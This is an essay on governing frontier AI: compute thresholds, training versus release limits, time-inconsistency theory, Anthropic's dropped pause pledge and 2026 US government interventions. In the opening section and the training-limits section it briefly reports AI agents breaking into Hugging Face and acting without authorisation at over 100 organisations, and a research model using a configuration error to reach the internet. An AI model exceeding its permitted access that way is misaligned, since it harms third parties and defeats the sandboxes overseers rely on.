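# Who should control frontier AI development: the government, an independent agency or an elected body

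## What is to be limited, and the kinds of body that could do it

Frontier AI means the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time. A handful of companies make them, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, and for most of the technology's history these companies have decided for themselves what to train and when to release it. People disagree about whether a public body should take over some of those decisions, and those who agree that it should often disagree about which body. The candidates are the elected government and its officials, a regulator whose heads the government cannot freely dismiss, an industry-funded body under public supervision, and a body whose members are elected by citizens or chosen by lot. Any of these bodies would set limits, meaning binding restrictions on training or releasing a model, such as a test it must pass, a licence, a cap or a stop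 order.

The choice became pressing in 2026. In July, AI agents from OpenAI (systems that carry out tasks without a person directing each step) broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, and by late October OpenAI had told more than 100 organisations about unauthorised activity by its agents, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026). OpenAI chose to pause parts of its training in August and again in September. The US government had intervened model by model in June, and in September President Trump signed a voluntary accord with the companies. In November, voters gave Democrats at least 259 seats to 173 in the House and 56 to 44 in the Senate, according to *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026). *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026), by the law firm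 Crowell & Moring, cites an exit poll in which 56% of voters called AI and data centres a crucial or major factor in their vote. Because the question combined the two, the result may reflect anger about electricity bills as much as fear of the models. In early December, Associated Press' *Beyond Nvidia, Democrats set their sights on preventing AI's worst harms* (2026) reported that lawmakers had plenty of bills but no agreement on which ideas should become law.

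### What counts as frontier AI

*AI Governance at the Frontier* (Narayanan, Ji and colleagues, 2025) defines frontier systems as those with capabilities "comparable to or slightly beyond the current cutting-edge". This description is reasonable but would make a poor legal test, because the cutting edge moves every few months and nobody can measure a model's capabilities before it exists. Lawmakers have therefore used a proxy, the number of arithmetic operations used to train a model. California's SB 53, a state law on safety disclosure, covers developers of models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations (Latham & Watkins, *California Assumes Role as Lead US Regulator of AI*, 2025). The *FRONTIER Act* (2026), a U.S. House bill that Congress has not passed, uses the same figure.

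Suppose a cluster has 100,000 chips, each able to perform 10¹⁵ operations a second and using 40% of that capacity for useful work. The cluster performs 4 × 10¹⁹ useful operations a second and passes 10²⁶ after 2.5 million seconds, or about 29 days. This measure is attractive to a regulator, who can estimate the total from the number of chips and the length of the run without looking at the model.

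Training compute is a seriously flawed proxy for capability, and *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance* (Ball and Ramakrishnan, 2025) describes its faults at length. It was a decent guide while developers improved models mainly by making them bigger. In September 2024 OpenAI released o1, which it had trained to reason at length before answering, and o1-mini, a much smaller model that beat many frontier models at coding and mathematics but almost certainly fell below the usual compute threshold. Such models also improve when they get more computing time per question, which a count of training operations does not measure. It is also unclear whether the count should include the computing used to generate synthetic training data, or how to treat a run that fails halfway and restarts from an earlier checkpoint. And because computing gets cheaper, a fixed threshold eventually covers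 models that are nowhere near the frontier.

Ball and Ramakrishnan would rather regulate the company than the model, with annual spending on research or computing as a possible trigger. They estimate that five to ten US firms are at the frontier, few enough to make this practicable. The House bill combines the two approaches. According to the Office of Rep. Lori Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026), it keeps the 10²⁶ threshold and adds tiers by revenue and AI spending, with the heaviest duties on developers that have revenues above $5 billion and at least $10 billion of AI spending over three years. An official may raise the thresholds as computing gets cheaper but may not lower them to cover a small, dangerous model, which is the harder half of Ball and Ramakrishnan's complaint.

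So even the definition of what to limit needs updating over time, and whoever updates it has a lot of power over who is covered.

### Limits on training and limits on release

OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) divides a model's life into three stages. In the research stage, the company trains and tests the model in sealed computing environments. In internal deployment, its employees use the model for practical work. In external deployment, customers get access to it.

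Limits on training apply before there is a finished product. The bluntest is a compute cap, which limits the number of operations a developer may use to train one model. A ban goes further. WLRN's *With doomsday AI scenarios floated, what regulations are lawmakers pushing?* (2026) reports that Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar have announced a bill against developing "superintelligence" at all. A more flexible limit sets conditions for continuing a run. The developer stops at agreed points, tests the partly trained model, and goes on only if the results are good enough. Help Net Security's *OpenAI puts major frontier AI training run on hold over cyber risks* (2026) reports that OpenAI imposed a similar condition on itself in August, when it held back its largest planned run of reinforcement learning (training in which a model learns from rewards) until smaller runs had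 yielded more evidence that the model would behave as intended.

Limits on release apply when a developer is about to make a model available to others, or has already done so. They include tests that the model must pass before release, a licence that the developer needs to sell access, and staged access, in which a few approved customers get the model before everyone else. They also include recall. Under *Article 93* of the EU's AI Act, the European Commission may request that a provider restrict, withdraw or recall a general-purpose model. Recall works only while the developer keeps the model on its own servers, because a company that has published the weights (the numbers that make up a trained model) cannot take back the copies that others have downloaded.

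OpenAI's own rulebook, the *Preparedness Framework*, combines the two kinds of limit. OpenAI may not release a model that reaches the "High" level of a dangerous capability until the company has sufficiently reduced the risk. At the "Critical" level, it must also have safeguards in place during development, whether or not it plans to release the model.

Much of the trouble in 2026 arose before models were released. The model that set off OpenAI's September pause was a research model that used a configuration error to gain limited access to the internet. A test at release would come too late to prevent such an event, yet most existing law focuses on release. The EU's rules on general-purpose models apply to providers who place them on the market, which according to the European Commission means first making them available there. The House bill addresses this gap. Its definition of "deploy"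 covers only making a model available to outsiders, so its clause on emergency orders lists "development, deployment, or internal use" separately.

Limits on training are harder to enforce than limits on finished models. A tester can examine a finished model much as a laboratory examines a drug. When a model is half-finished, the controller has to judge what the next month of training will add, using evidence held by the company, and each week of delay leaves very expensive machines idle.

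### Five powers

A body that controls frontier AI may hold any of five powers, and it need not hold them all.

A controlling body may set the standard by deciding what a test measures and what result counts as failure. It may also inspect models. *Article 92* of the EU's AI Act lets the Commission's AI Office evaluate a model, appoint outside experts to help, and request access to the model, including its source code. The body may approve or refuse a particular release. Techzine's *OpenAI postpones GPT-5.6 and IPO* reports that, by the account OpenAI's chief executive gave his staff, the US government did this for GPT-5.6 by approving customers one at a time. The body may also stop a model that is already in training or in use, and it may punish by fines or prosecution.

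These powers are very unequal. A body that only sets standards can be slow and still useful. One that only inspects depends on somebody else to act on what it finds. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the US Commerce Department's unit for testing AI models, has been weaker still, because its work with OpenAI, Anthropic and DeepMind is voluntary, according to Broadband Breakfast's *AI Preemption Battle Lands in Congress With Substantive Discussion Draft* (2026). The powers to decide on one model and to stop it affect the most money, so they attract most of the political pressure.

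Licensing and stop-order schemes also differ in what happens when the regulator does nothing. Licensing blocks the release, because the developer needs approval, while a stop-order scheme lets it go ahead. The House bill uses stop orders, and a final emergency order lapses after 90 days unless the Commerce Secretary makes a new finding of danger. An overworked, underfunded or frightened body will tend to do nothing, so the choice of default may decide more cases than any wording about acceptable risk.

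Where no law has assigned these powers, the developers hold most of them. OpenAI writes its own standard for releases. Its Safety Advisory Group, made up of company leaders, recommends which safeguards a release needs, other leaders accept or reject the recommendation, and a board committee oversees the result. Even if the people involved are excellent, the company that gains from a release also decides on it.

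### Five questions to ask of any body

The names of public bodies are a bad guide to how they work. An "authority" may be a minister's private office, and a "commission" may answer to nobody for years at a time. Five questions give a better picture:

- Who appoints its heads?
- Who can dismiss them?
- Who funds it?
- Who can overrule it?
- To whom does it give reasons?

The table gives the usual answers for five kinds of body. Real ones often mix them.

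| Kind of body | Appoints its heads | Can dismiss them | Funds it | Can overrule it | Hears its reasons |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Government department | Head of government, in the US with Senate consent | Head of government, at will | Legislature, year by year | Head of government, courts, legislature | Head of government, legislature, courts |
| Independent agency | Government, for fixed terms | Government, only for causes that the statute lists | Legislature, or the agency's own fees | Courts, legislature by new statute | Legislature, courts, public |
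| Self-regulatory organisation | Member firms and its own board | Its board, in some cases the supervising agency | Member firms | Supervising agency, then courts | Supervising agency, member firms |
| Elected commission | Voters | Voters, at the next election or by recall | Legislature, or a levy on firms | Courts, legislature by new statute | Voters, courts |
| Citizens' assembly | The convening body picks a chair; a lottery picks the members | Rarely arises, since it dissolves after reporting | The convening body | The convening body, unless the law binds it | The convening body, public |

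Government control here means that the head of government, ministers, or officials they can direct and dismiss set and lift the limits. The House bill would create this kind of control. The Commerce Secretary would appoint an Under Secretary for AI Security and consult that official before issuing a stop order, but could issue it without the official's agreement. The Super Intelligence Force, which Trump announced in October to coordinate federal AI policy, has an even shorter chain of command. It reports directly to him and his chief of staff, according to Hindustan Times' *After White House accord, Trump announces formation of Super Intelligence Force*.

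An independent agency differs from a department mostly in how its heads can be dismissed. The government still chooses them, but it cannot sack them for a decision it dislikes, at least under the statute. Political scientists use the term "insulation" for the combination of fixed terms, protection from dismissal and a separate source of money.

Funding deserves more attention than it usually gets, because a legislature that would never vote to abolish a regulator may still leave it without staff. *The FRONTIER Act barely creates its implementing office*, a critique of the House bill, notes that the bill creates its new office through a definition, whereas an earlier draft authorised $100 million a year for CAISI and let it pay technical experts above the normal government scale. An industry levy avoids relying on the legislature for money, but it gives the firms influence over the regulator.

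A self-regulatory organisation is a private body that makes and enforces rules for the firms that fund it, under the supervision of a public agency. The standard American example is the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), which regulates stockbrokers under the Securities and Exchange Commission. Eastland and Cook reported in *US considers creating Finra-like watchdog to vet advanced AI models* that the Trump administration was considering something similar for AI in July 2026.

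Voters can elect a commission solely to oversee frontier AI development, or they can vote directly on a measure. Americans already vote directly on data centres, and in November 2026 they passed more than 40 measures to restrict them, by Crowell & Moring's count. Members of a citizens' assembly are chosen by lottery instead of election. They hear evidence from specialists, deliberate, and then recommend or decide.

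### Expert, independent and elected

"Expert", "independent" and "elected" are separate properties, and a body can have any combination of them. People in this debate often speak as though there were a single scale from experts to politicians.

The US Federal Aviation Administration is the clearest case of an expert regulator that is not independent. It employs engineers and test pilots, and a new airliner cannot enter service without its certificate, so it is about as expert as any regulator. But it is part of the Department of Transportation. The president appoints its administrator for a five-year term, with the Senate's consent, and can dismiss the administrator before the term ends. A government department could therefore employ skilled people to test frontier models, so the argument for independence has to rest on something other than skill.

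"Independent" is also ambiguous, because people use it to mean independent of government or independent of industry. Eastland and Cook describe the FINRA-style plan as one for an independent regulator, but FINRA itself is funded by the industry it regulates. The independent verification organisations in the House bill would have to show that they are independent of the AI industry, but an official appointed by the Commerce Secretary would license them. An independent agency in the strict sense is independent of ministers, but this alone does not guarantee that it is independent of firms.

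An elected body can also be independent of the executive and have expert staff. Voters choose a president on the economy, immigration and many other issues at once, so those who care about AI have little chance to express that with their vote. Arizona's voters separately elect the members of the state's Corporation Commission, which sets electricity rates. The commissioners do not owe their seats to the governor, and they employ engineers and accountants to examine the utilities' figures.

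## Why a promised limit may not be kept

Whichever body controls frontier AI has to announce its limits before developers plan their next models and enforce them after the models exist. By then the developer has spent its money and customers are waiting, so enforcing a limit that looked sensible a year earlier may seem to waste a useful product. Economists call a policy time-inconsistent when it was the best one to announce but is no longer the best one to carry out, because other people have already acted on the announcement. Developers who expect the body to give way will ignore the limit from the start. The body therefore needs credibility, meaning that developers expect it to enforce its limits.

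### The flood plain

As Fischer (1988) recounts, until 1977 giving policymakers discretion seemed at least as good as binding them to any rule, because they could always choose to do what the rule would have prescribed. Economists who favored rules usually replied that officials knew too little to use their discretion well.

Kydland and Prescott (1977) showed in *Rules Rather than Discretion* that even a well-informed and well-meaning government may not keep a promised limit. Their simplest example is a flood plain. Society would be best off if nobody built houses there, but if people do build, the best course is to protect them with dams and levees, despite the expense. The government can announce that it will never pay for flood protection, and people who believed this would live somewhere else. But people can predict that the government will protect the houses once they are built, so they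 build them, and the army's engineers then build the dams. Each government decision is the right one at the time, yet the outcome is worse than if a law had prohibited the houses.

The mathematics is short. Let x₁ be what people do in the first period and p₂ the policy that the government adopts in the second. A government that waits until the second period treats x₁ as history. But x₁ depended on what people expected p₂ to be, so the best plan, made at the outset, has to count one more term:

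(effect of p₂ on x₁) × (total effect of x₁ on social welfare)

A government that decides late leaves out the term for how expected policy affects society through people's early decisions. Its choice matches the best plan only if that term is zero, which requires that people ignore expected policy when they make those decisions or that the decisions make no difference to society. Neither condition is plausible for a developer deciding how much safety work to do.

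In this argument, promised limits may not be kept because nothing makes future officials count the effect of their choices on decisions that people make today. Hiring cleverer or more honest officials would not change that. The problem also does not require a conflict of interest. Stokey (2003), in *"Rules vs. Discretion" After Twenty-Five Years*, stresses that the result holds even in a society of identical households with identical tastes, so it would hold even if every lobbyist were removed. Nor does it require short-sightedness, since Kydland and Prescott's policymaker takes the whole future into account.

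A rule in this sense can be flexible. The St. Louis Fed's *Rules vs. Discretion* distinguishes plans that prescribe the same action in all circumstances from plans that vary the action with circumstances. Both kinds constrain the policymaker in advance.

### The same argument with inflation

Barro and Gordon (1983), in *Rules, Discretion and Reputation in a Model of Monetary Policy*, put the argument into a form that gives exact answers. A central bank chooses the inflation rate, π, after the public has formed an expectation of it, πᵉ. The loss to society is

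L = ½aπ² − b(π − πᵉ)

where a and b are positive numbers. The term ½aπ² is the cost of inflation, which grows faster as inflation climbs. The term b(π − πᵉ) is the gain from inflation that people did not expect, which can raise employment for a while and reduces the real value of the government's debts.

Under discretion, the bank takes πᵉ as given and chooses π to minimize L. The derivative of L with respect to π is aπ − b, and setting it to zero gives π = b/a. The public can do the same calculation, so it also expects b/a. Inflation then matches expectations, so the gain from surprise disappears and the loss is ½a(b/a)², or b²/(2a).

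A bank that can bind itself chooses π and πᵉ together, because people expect whatever inflation rate it has committed to. The surprise is zero at any rate it picks, so its loss is ½aπ², which falls to zero at π = 0. With a = 1 and b = 4, the free bank produces inflation of 4 and a loss of 8, but no more jobs than the bound bank, which has zero inflation and zero loss.

But once the public expects zero inflation, the bank can always do better by breaking its promise. Inflating at b/a lowers the loss from zero to −b²/2a. Barro and Gordon call this gain the temptation. It grows with b, which they expect to be high in recessions and wars.

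### A model that fails its test

The following numbers carry the argument over to AI. They are an illustration and not an estimate of anything.

In a hypothetical case, a government announces that it will block any model that fails a safety test. Safety work that guarantees a pass would cost the developer 2. Without it, the model has a one-half chance of passing. Release is worth 10 to the developer and 10 to society as a whole, including the developer's earnings. Releasing a model that failed the test would do expected harm of 8 to people other than the developer.

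A developer will do the work if it believes the threat, because it earns 10 − 2 = 8 by doing so and an average of ½ × 10 = 5 if it skips the work and hopes to pass. The model then passes, and society gets 8.

Suppose a model has failed. Releasing it is worth 10 − 8 = 2 to society, and blocking it is worth nothing, so a government that judges the case on its merits will allow the release. The developer foresees this and skips the work, since it can release the model either way and earns 10 instead of 8. Society gets 10 half the time and 2 the other half, which averages 6.

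| What the developer expects after a failure | What the developer does | What the government does after a failure | Society gets, on average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Government blocks | Safety work | No failure occurs | 8 |
| Government relents | Skips the work | Relents | 6 |
| Government relents | Skips the work | Blocks | 5 |

The bottom row is the worst outcome. If the government enforces a threat that developers didn't believe, society gets neither the useful models nor the safety work. Strict enforcement therefore helps society only if developers expect it.

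Developers do not have to be certain that the government will block a failed model. If p is the chance that it will, a developer that skips the work earns 10 − 5p on average. When p exceeds 0.4, this is less than the 8 it would earn by doing the work. In this example, an official who would block a failed model half of the time is strict enough, provided that the developer knows it.

If a model that failed its test would bring benefits of 10 but do harm of 12, releasing it would leave society worse off by 2, and the government would block it even without having promised to. Time inconsistency is therefore a problem with models that are dangerous enough to be worth making safer and useful enough to be worth releasing anyway. The government can be expected to block catastrophic models only if the official deciding recognizes the full harm, which is an estimate that experts dispute, while the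 benefit is backed by named customers and a revenue forecast. Developers can also make a refusal more damaging by signing customers before the test, much as each new house on the flood plain strengthens the case for a levee.

Governments have the same difficulty in other fields. Money and Banking's *Time Consistency* lists prudential regulation (the rules meant to keep banks solvent) and tax policy alongside monetary policy. A finance minister may promise never to rescue a reckless bank, but will probably change their mind when the bank is about to fail.

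In Kydland and Prescott's flood plain example, the government could also avoid the problem by prohibiting the houses instead of threatening not to build dams. Officials could similarly require AI developers to do safety work and check it during training, so that officials never have to reject a finished model that already has customers. This is a reason to prefer limits on training to limits on release, even though limits on training are hard to enforce.

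### Breaking a promise of leniency

A government may also promise light regulation to attract investment, then break that promise. Once companies have built data centres and trained models, they cannot recover what they spent by leaving, so the government can tighten the rules without driving them away. Economists call this the hold-up problem.

In another invented example, a project costs 6 and earns 10 under the promised rules but only 4 under tighter ones. A developer that trusts the promise expects a profit of 4 and builds. If the rules tighten after it has spent the 6, it carries on, because earning 4 is better than earning nothing. A developer that expects the rules to tighten does not build, because it would lose 2.

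Kydland and Prescott's second example, patents, has the same structure. Once an invention exists, the efficient policy is to let everybody copy it, but few people would recommend this, because inventors who expected it would not bother to invent. Barro and Gordon describe a tax on existing capital in similar terms. The tax can't discourage investment that has already been made, but people who expect it invest less.

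Hold-up can also discourage spending on safety, which should concern even those who want less investment in frontier AI. If a developer builds an expensive secure testing facility to meet one standard and the next administration replaces that standard, the facility loses much of its value. Kydland and Prescott point out that a change of administration alters expectations immediately. Developers therefore need to believe both that the controlling body will enforce the limits it has announced and that it will not impose harsher ones merely because they can no longer back out. These two kinds of credibility can conflict, since a body that can tighten its rules quickly when a new danger appears can also do so for worse reasons.

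### Reputation as a remedy

A government that faces the same choice repeatedly may keep its promise now so that people will believe its later ones. In Barro and Gordon's model, a central bank that inflates more than it promised loses the public's trust for one period, during which people expect the discretionary rate, b/a. After that they trust it again.

Take a promise of zero inflation. Breaking it gains the bank b²/2a now and costs it b²/2a next period. The bank gives next period a weight of q, which is less than 1, so the gain is larger than the cost and nobody believes the promise. A less ambitious promise can survive. If the bank promises an inflation rate of π, then

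- the gain from cheating is (a/2)(b/a − π)²
- the cost of lost trust is q(a/2)[(b/a)² − π²]

As π rises from zero, the gain shrinks faster than the cost. The two are equal at

π = (b/a) × (1 − q)/(1 + q)

and this is the lowest inflation rate that the bank can credibly promise. With q = 0.9 it is about 5% of the discretionary rate, and with q = 0.5 it is a third. Reputation thus does part of the work of a binding rule, and it does more for a policymaker who cares about the future.

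In a version of their model where b, the benefit of surprise inflation, changes from year to year, Barro and Gordon find that the central bank should sometimes accept low inflation that is painful and seems pointless. It should do this when building credibility does little harm, so that it has credibility in an emergency. An AI regulator might likewise enforce a limit strictly when delaying a model would do society little harm, so that developers believe it will also enforce the limit when a delay would be more harmful.

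The AI example shows how easily the remedy can fail. Blocking a failed model makes society worse off by 2 today, while being believed is worth 8 − 6 = 2 at each later release. If the government would lose its credibility for only one later release by relenting, the future loss is 2q, which is less than 2, so it relents. If it would lose its credibility for good, the loss is 2q/(1 − q), which is more than 2 if q is above one half, so in that case it blocks the model.

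Here q must also include the chance that another comparable decision will arise and that the same people will be responsible for it. A minister who expects to leave office within the year has a low q. If everyone knows which decision will be the last, the government has no reputation to protect at that point and will relent. It then has no reputation to protect at the decision before that either, and the same reasoning applies to every earlier decision.

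A central bank makes similar policy decisions many times a year, indefinitely. A frontier regulator would supervise perhaps five to ten companies, and each major model would differ from the last. The regulator could easily call any concession a special case, and developers would struggle to tell whether it was. Barro and Gordon also note that the risk of losing its reputation won't hold a policymaker to a promise if it can restore that reputation instantly. A government might come close to doing so by opening a new AI office after each embarrassment. And if a model does lasting harm, there may be no later decision in which anyone can apply the lesson.

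If concern for its reputation is not enough to make a government keep a promised limit, the government can write the limit into a law that is slow to change, or give the decision to an official who worries about the danger more than it does.

### Anthropic's pause pledge

One prominent promise about AI development has already been withdrawn, though it came from a company. In September 2023 Anthropic published its Responsible Scaling Policy, which set out the safeguards it had to have in place at each level of dangerous capability before going further. PC Gamer's *Anthropic ditches its defining safety promise to pause dangerous AI development* quotes the original requirement to "temporarily pause training of more powerful models" if the company's safety procedures fell behind. The pledge was never absolute, because according to Williams and Freund, in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, a footnote allowed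 Anthropic to lower its safeguards in an extreme emergency, and a later version widened this to cover cases where a rival was about to pass a danger threshold without equivalent protection.

On 24 February 2026 Anthropic replaced the policy and dropped the pledge. The new *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) attributes the change to a collective action problem, in which a developer that paused alone would lose its ability to do safety research while the developers with the weakest protections set the pace. Anthropic now promises to delay a highly capable model if it has a clear lead, or if it has strong evidence that all its relevant competitors can make a strong case for their own safety and it has not yet matched them. It presents most of the tougher measures as recommendations for the whole industry.

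Anthropic (2026) gave three further reasons in its announcement: its capability thresholds had proved far more ambiguous than it had expected, Washington had become more interested in competitiveness than in safety, and one company might be unable to achieve some of the safeguards that the old policy implied for later models. The announcement cites a study by the think tank RAND, which found that protection against theft by the most capable states is "currently not possible" and would probably need help from the national security community.

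Holden Karnofsky, who led the rewrite, puts less weight on competition and describes the change mainly as fixing a bad design (*Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, 2026). Anthropic's leaders thought their models might well reach the next thresholds within two years, and he saw no plausible way to have the required protection ready by then without something close to a pause, perhaps for years. He says this put "an enormous amount of pressure" on staff to declare that the models lacked the relevant capabilities. He does not think Anthropic made unreasonable judgments as a result, but he did not want to keep working under that pressure.

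I find this the most useful detail in the episode for anyone designing a public regulator, because it describes how a limit can fail without anyone repealing it.

Testers who know that failing a model will cause a major dispute have a reason to pass it. Having the test run by people who don't bear the consequences of the result would reduce that pressure.

The episode fits the theory only in part. As the theory predicts, the pledge was worth making in 2023, when Anthropic hoped other companies would copy it, and several adopted broadly similar frameworks. By 2026 it threatened to become expensive and was no longer worth keeping. In Kydland and Prescott's theory, however, the government breaks its promise without having learned anything new, whereas Anthropic says it learned that its thresholds were hard to measure and that its political hopes were wrong. Outsiders cannot easily tell whether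 a company has learned something or just finds its promise inconvenient. Karnofsky wants it to be "hard to change good policies for bad reasons, not hard to change all policies".

Anthropic's reputation suffered, much as Barro and Gordon's model would predict. In *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz reports that many outsiders who follow the company closely thought it had broken its commitments, and that some now regard all such promises from AI laboratories as worthless. Williams and Freund reacted negatively at first but came to accept the change. They had doubted that Anthropic would ever pause, and they preferred an honest statement of its limits to a promise it would not keep.

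Nine months later, Anthropic did pause the general release of new advanced models, and it moved the early training of its next model from November to January, according to Scripps News' *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*. It also introduced a 14-day wait before it uses a newly trained model for research on future ones. Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model*, reported that the company's shares jumped on the news. One day's share price is weak evidence, but it counts against the assumption that investors always punish restraint. A company can evidently pause without having pledged to, but it can also resume whenever it likes. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026), who runs Anthropic, outlines legislation and presents the measures as first steps that the company hopes to formalise over time.

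Whether a public limit would solve the problem that Anthropic describes depends partly on whether developers would hold back if their rivals did. Joe Carlsmith, who works at Anthropic but writes in a personal capacity, argues that a race between AI developers need not be a prisoner's dilemma, in which each side does better by racing whatever the other does. In his example of two countries, the risk of human extinction is 50% if you build superintelligence first, 60% if your rival does, and 10% if neither of you rushes. You would race if your rival were racing, but if it held back, you may well prefer to hold back too. Each side therefore needs assurance that the other will hold back. Karnofsky doubts that this describes today's companies, because some firms close behind the leaders would treat a rival's pause as an opportunity.

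A limit that binds every developer in a country works on either view, because no company has to rely on its competitors' goodwill. Carlsmith is comparatively optimistic about domestic regulation for this reason. But the limit then depends on the government's credibility, and a government that worries about foreign rivals could make an excuse similar to Anthropic's for not keeping it.

### Where the comparison with money strains

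Kydland and Prescott assume that society has an agreed objective. Monetary policy comes fairly close, because most people want low and stable inflation and a central bank can publish a numerical target. Frontier AI has no equivalent target. People disagree about how much risk is acceptable and whether slower progress would be good or bad. This makes it hard to say whether an official who approves a model has broken a promise or made a reasonable adjustment. Kydland and Prescott wanted rules to be simple so that everyone would notice a deviation. They also thought steady money growth and constant tax rates were safer than active management. AI policy has no similarly neutral default, since some people would call a standstill the cautious choice and others would say the same of leaving developers alone.

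Feedback is also much poorer for AI than for monetary policy. Statistical offices publish inflation figures every month, so the public soon learns whether the central bank kept its word. Anthropic switched on stronger protections against biological misuse in May 2025 because it could no longer show that the risk was low. More than nine months later, after a large randomised trial, it could not show that the risk was high either. More powerful models are available by the time such a study finishes.

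Rare disasters make this worse, because reputation works badly when the public cannot tell good decisions from lucky ones. In the example above, the expected harm of 8 could be a one-in-a-thousand chance of a harm of 8,000. Then 999 of every 1,000 failed models would do no damage after release, and an official who relented would look right almost every time. An official who blocked them would annoy the companies and have no visible benefit to point to.

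Finally, excessive inflation is painful but reversible. In Barro and Gordon's model, a central bank that breaks its promise is punished in the next period, and then everything continues as before. A regulator that relaxes its limit for the wrong AI model may not get a second chance. This strengthens the case for binding the regulator in advance, because it cannot safely build credibility by making mistakes and recovering from them.

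Binding whoever controls frontier AI to a rule also risks binding them to the wrong one. Kydland and Prescott suggested that Congress legislate rules for monetary and fiscal policy that take effect only after two years, which would make discretion nearly impossible. When Anthropic wrote its first Responsible Scaling Policy in September 2023, its models were essentially chat interfaces. By February 2026 they could browse the web, run code and carry out long tasks on their own. A rule written in 2023 with a two-year delay would have applied limits designed for chatbots to these agents.

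## The case for control by the elected government

AI models change so quickly that somebody must be able to revise the limits on them, and the elected government has the simplest claim to that job because voters chose it and can dismiss it. A head of government can also direct every department at once, read secret intelligence, act within days and bargain with foreign states. Neither an independent agency nor a separate elected body can do all of this.

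Elena Kagan, now a Supreme Court justice, made the general argument for presidential control of agencies in *Presidential Administration* (2001). She had worked in President Clinton's White House, and she described how he took charge of regulation by sending agencies formal directives about what to propose and then announcing the results as his own.

Kagan thought presidential control of agencies made government more accountable. Few citizens could name the official who wrote a particular rule, but everyone knows who the president is. A president also needs support from the whole country, whereas an agency left to itself may listen mostly to the industry it regulates and a few members of Congress. She also thought presidential control made government more effective, because a president can set priorities across agencies and act while Congress is deadlocked.

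Kagan answered the claim that experts should decide by arguing that most regulation involves value judgments, which experts have no special authority to make. A tester may be able to estimate how much a model would help a hacker, but whether better medical research is worth that risk is a political question, and in Kagan's view someone whom voters can punish should answer it.

The presidents Kagan discusses mostly worked through agencies that Congress had created, and their directives often led to ordinary rules, which were published in draft and opened for comment. Much of what the US government did to AI developers in 2026 skipped those steps.

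### A Cabinet regulator and the Chinese system

Senator Sanders and Representative Casar would give control to a new Cabinet-level agency. The Blaze's *Bern notice*, a critical article by Justin Haskins, describes the plan from a summary by Sanders' office. The plan would ban superintelligence permanently and pause other advanced AI development until the agency had written safety rules and a process for reviewing models. The agency would monitor frontier systems throughout development and oversee the removal of dangerous capabilities and the destruction of prohibited systems. People who broke the rules could go to prison for up to 20 years, and companies could face what the summary calls the "corporate death penalty".

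Haskins accepts that the dangers are serious, but he worries mainly that officials would use such powers to favour politically connected companies or particular ideologies. He would rather disperse power among the states. The plan's supporters also have reason to worry, because presidents choose their Cabinet and Trump would nominate the first head of the agency if Congress passed the bill before January 2029. Anyone who favours government control has to be willing to give these powers to a president they did not vote for.

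China already has direct administrative control over generative AI services. Since August 2023, its *Interim Measures for the Management of Generative AI Services* have required companies to undergo a security assessment and register their algorithms with the Cyberspace Administration of China before offering the public a service that could influence opinion. The Administration is very close to the country's leaders, since it shares its staff with the office of a Communist Party commission that Xi Jinping chairs. Under a 2024 technical standard, companies should keep a bank of at least 2,000 test questions and check that at least 90% of a sample of the answers are acceptable.

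Chinese companies have released hundreds of services under this system, so government review before release need not stop an industry. But the system is weak evidence about catastrophic risk because it mostly regulates content, and the first category of risk in the 2024 standard is violating "core socialist values". Chinese voters also cannot dismiss the people in charge, so the system has the speed Kagan wanted but not the accountability.

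### The American interventions of 2026

In April, Anthropic announced Mythos, a model with powerful cyber capabilities. Officials in the Trump White House first drafted a modest executive order that would let developers voluntarily show their models to the government before release. Frazier and Rozenshtein (2026) report in *AI Governance by Phone Call* that the White House invited the heads of the leading AI companies to a signing ceremony in May, then cancelled it about three hours beforehand, when some of them were already on their way. David Sacks, the president's former AI adviser, had called Trump that morning, reportedly to warn that a voluntary system could turn into compulsory licensing and help China take the lead.

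The revised order Trump signed on 2 June gives the government up to 30 days with a model before the developer releases it to other trusted partners, according to BGR's *Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security Executive Order* (2026), an analysis by a lobbying firm. The May draft had allowed 90 days, and some people in the industry had wanted 14. A classified test of hacking ability determines which models the order covers. The White House's *President Donald J. Trump Promotes Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026) emphasises that the order does not authorise any mandatory licensing or approval before release.

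Ten days later, on 12 June, the Commerce Department sent Anthropic an export control directive barring all foreign nationals from using its most advanced models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5. The ban applied to foreign nationals abroad, in the United States and on Anthropic's own staff. To be sure of complying, Anthropic disabled both models for every customer.

The government was worried that users could "jailbreak" Fable, or get around its safeguards. In its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), Anthropic complained that the government's letter gave no specific details and that officials had supplied only verbal evidence of one narrow technique, which amounted to asking the model to read some code and fix its flaws. Anthropic said that other public models could do the same, and that applying this standard to everyone would stop nearly all new releases.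 It still wanted the government to be able to block unsafe models, but through a statutory process that was "transparent, fair, clear, and grounded in technical facts".

In late June officials let more than 100 US companies and federal agencies use Mythos again, and on 30 June they lifted the controls on both models. Fable returned the next day. Bove (2026), in *Anthropic's AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff*, reports that Anthropic promised to let federal authorities test its frontier models before release, and to work with Amazon, Microsoft and Google on a common scale for the severity of jailbreaks.

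Meanwhile, two White House offices asked OpenAI to restrict GPT-5.6 to partners the government had approved. Axios reported in *Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release* (2026) that this was the first US request of this kind before a launch. On 26 June OpenAI gave about 20 companies access to the new models, of which Sol was the most powerful. In *Previewing GPT‑5.6 Sol* (2026), OpenAI accepted the arrangement as a "short-term step" but said it should not become the long-term default, because it kept useful tools from people defending computer systems and from others.

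OpenAI released the models to everyone on 9 July. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, said the company had made "many changes" after a "collaborative back and forth" with the administration, whose technical abilities he called "impressive", according to Axios' *OpenAI releases GPT-5.6 and ChatGPT Work tool* (2026). The article does not list the changes. OpenAI had described several safeguards when the preview began, including automated checks that can pause an answer while a larger model reviews the conversation, but these came before the two weeks of restricted access. Neither account shows whether the government's intervention made Sol safer.

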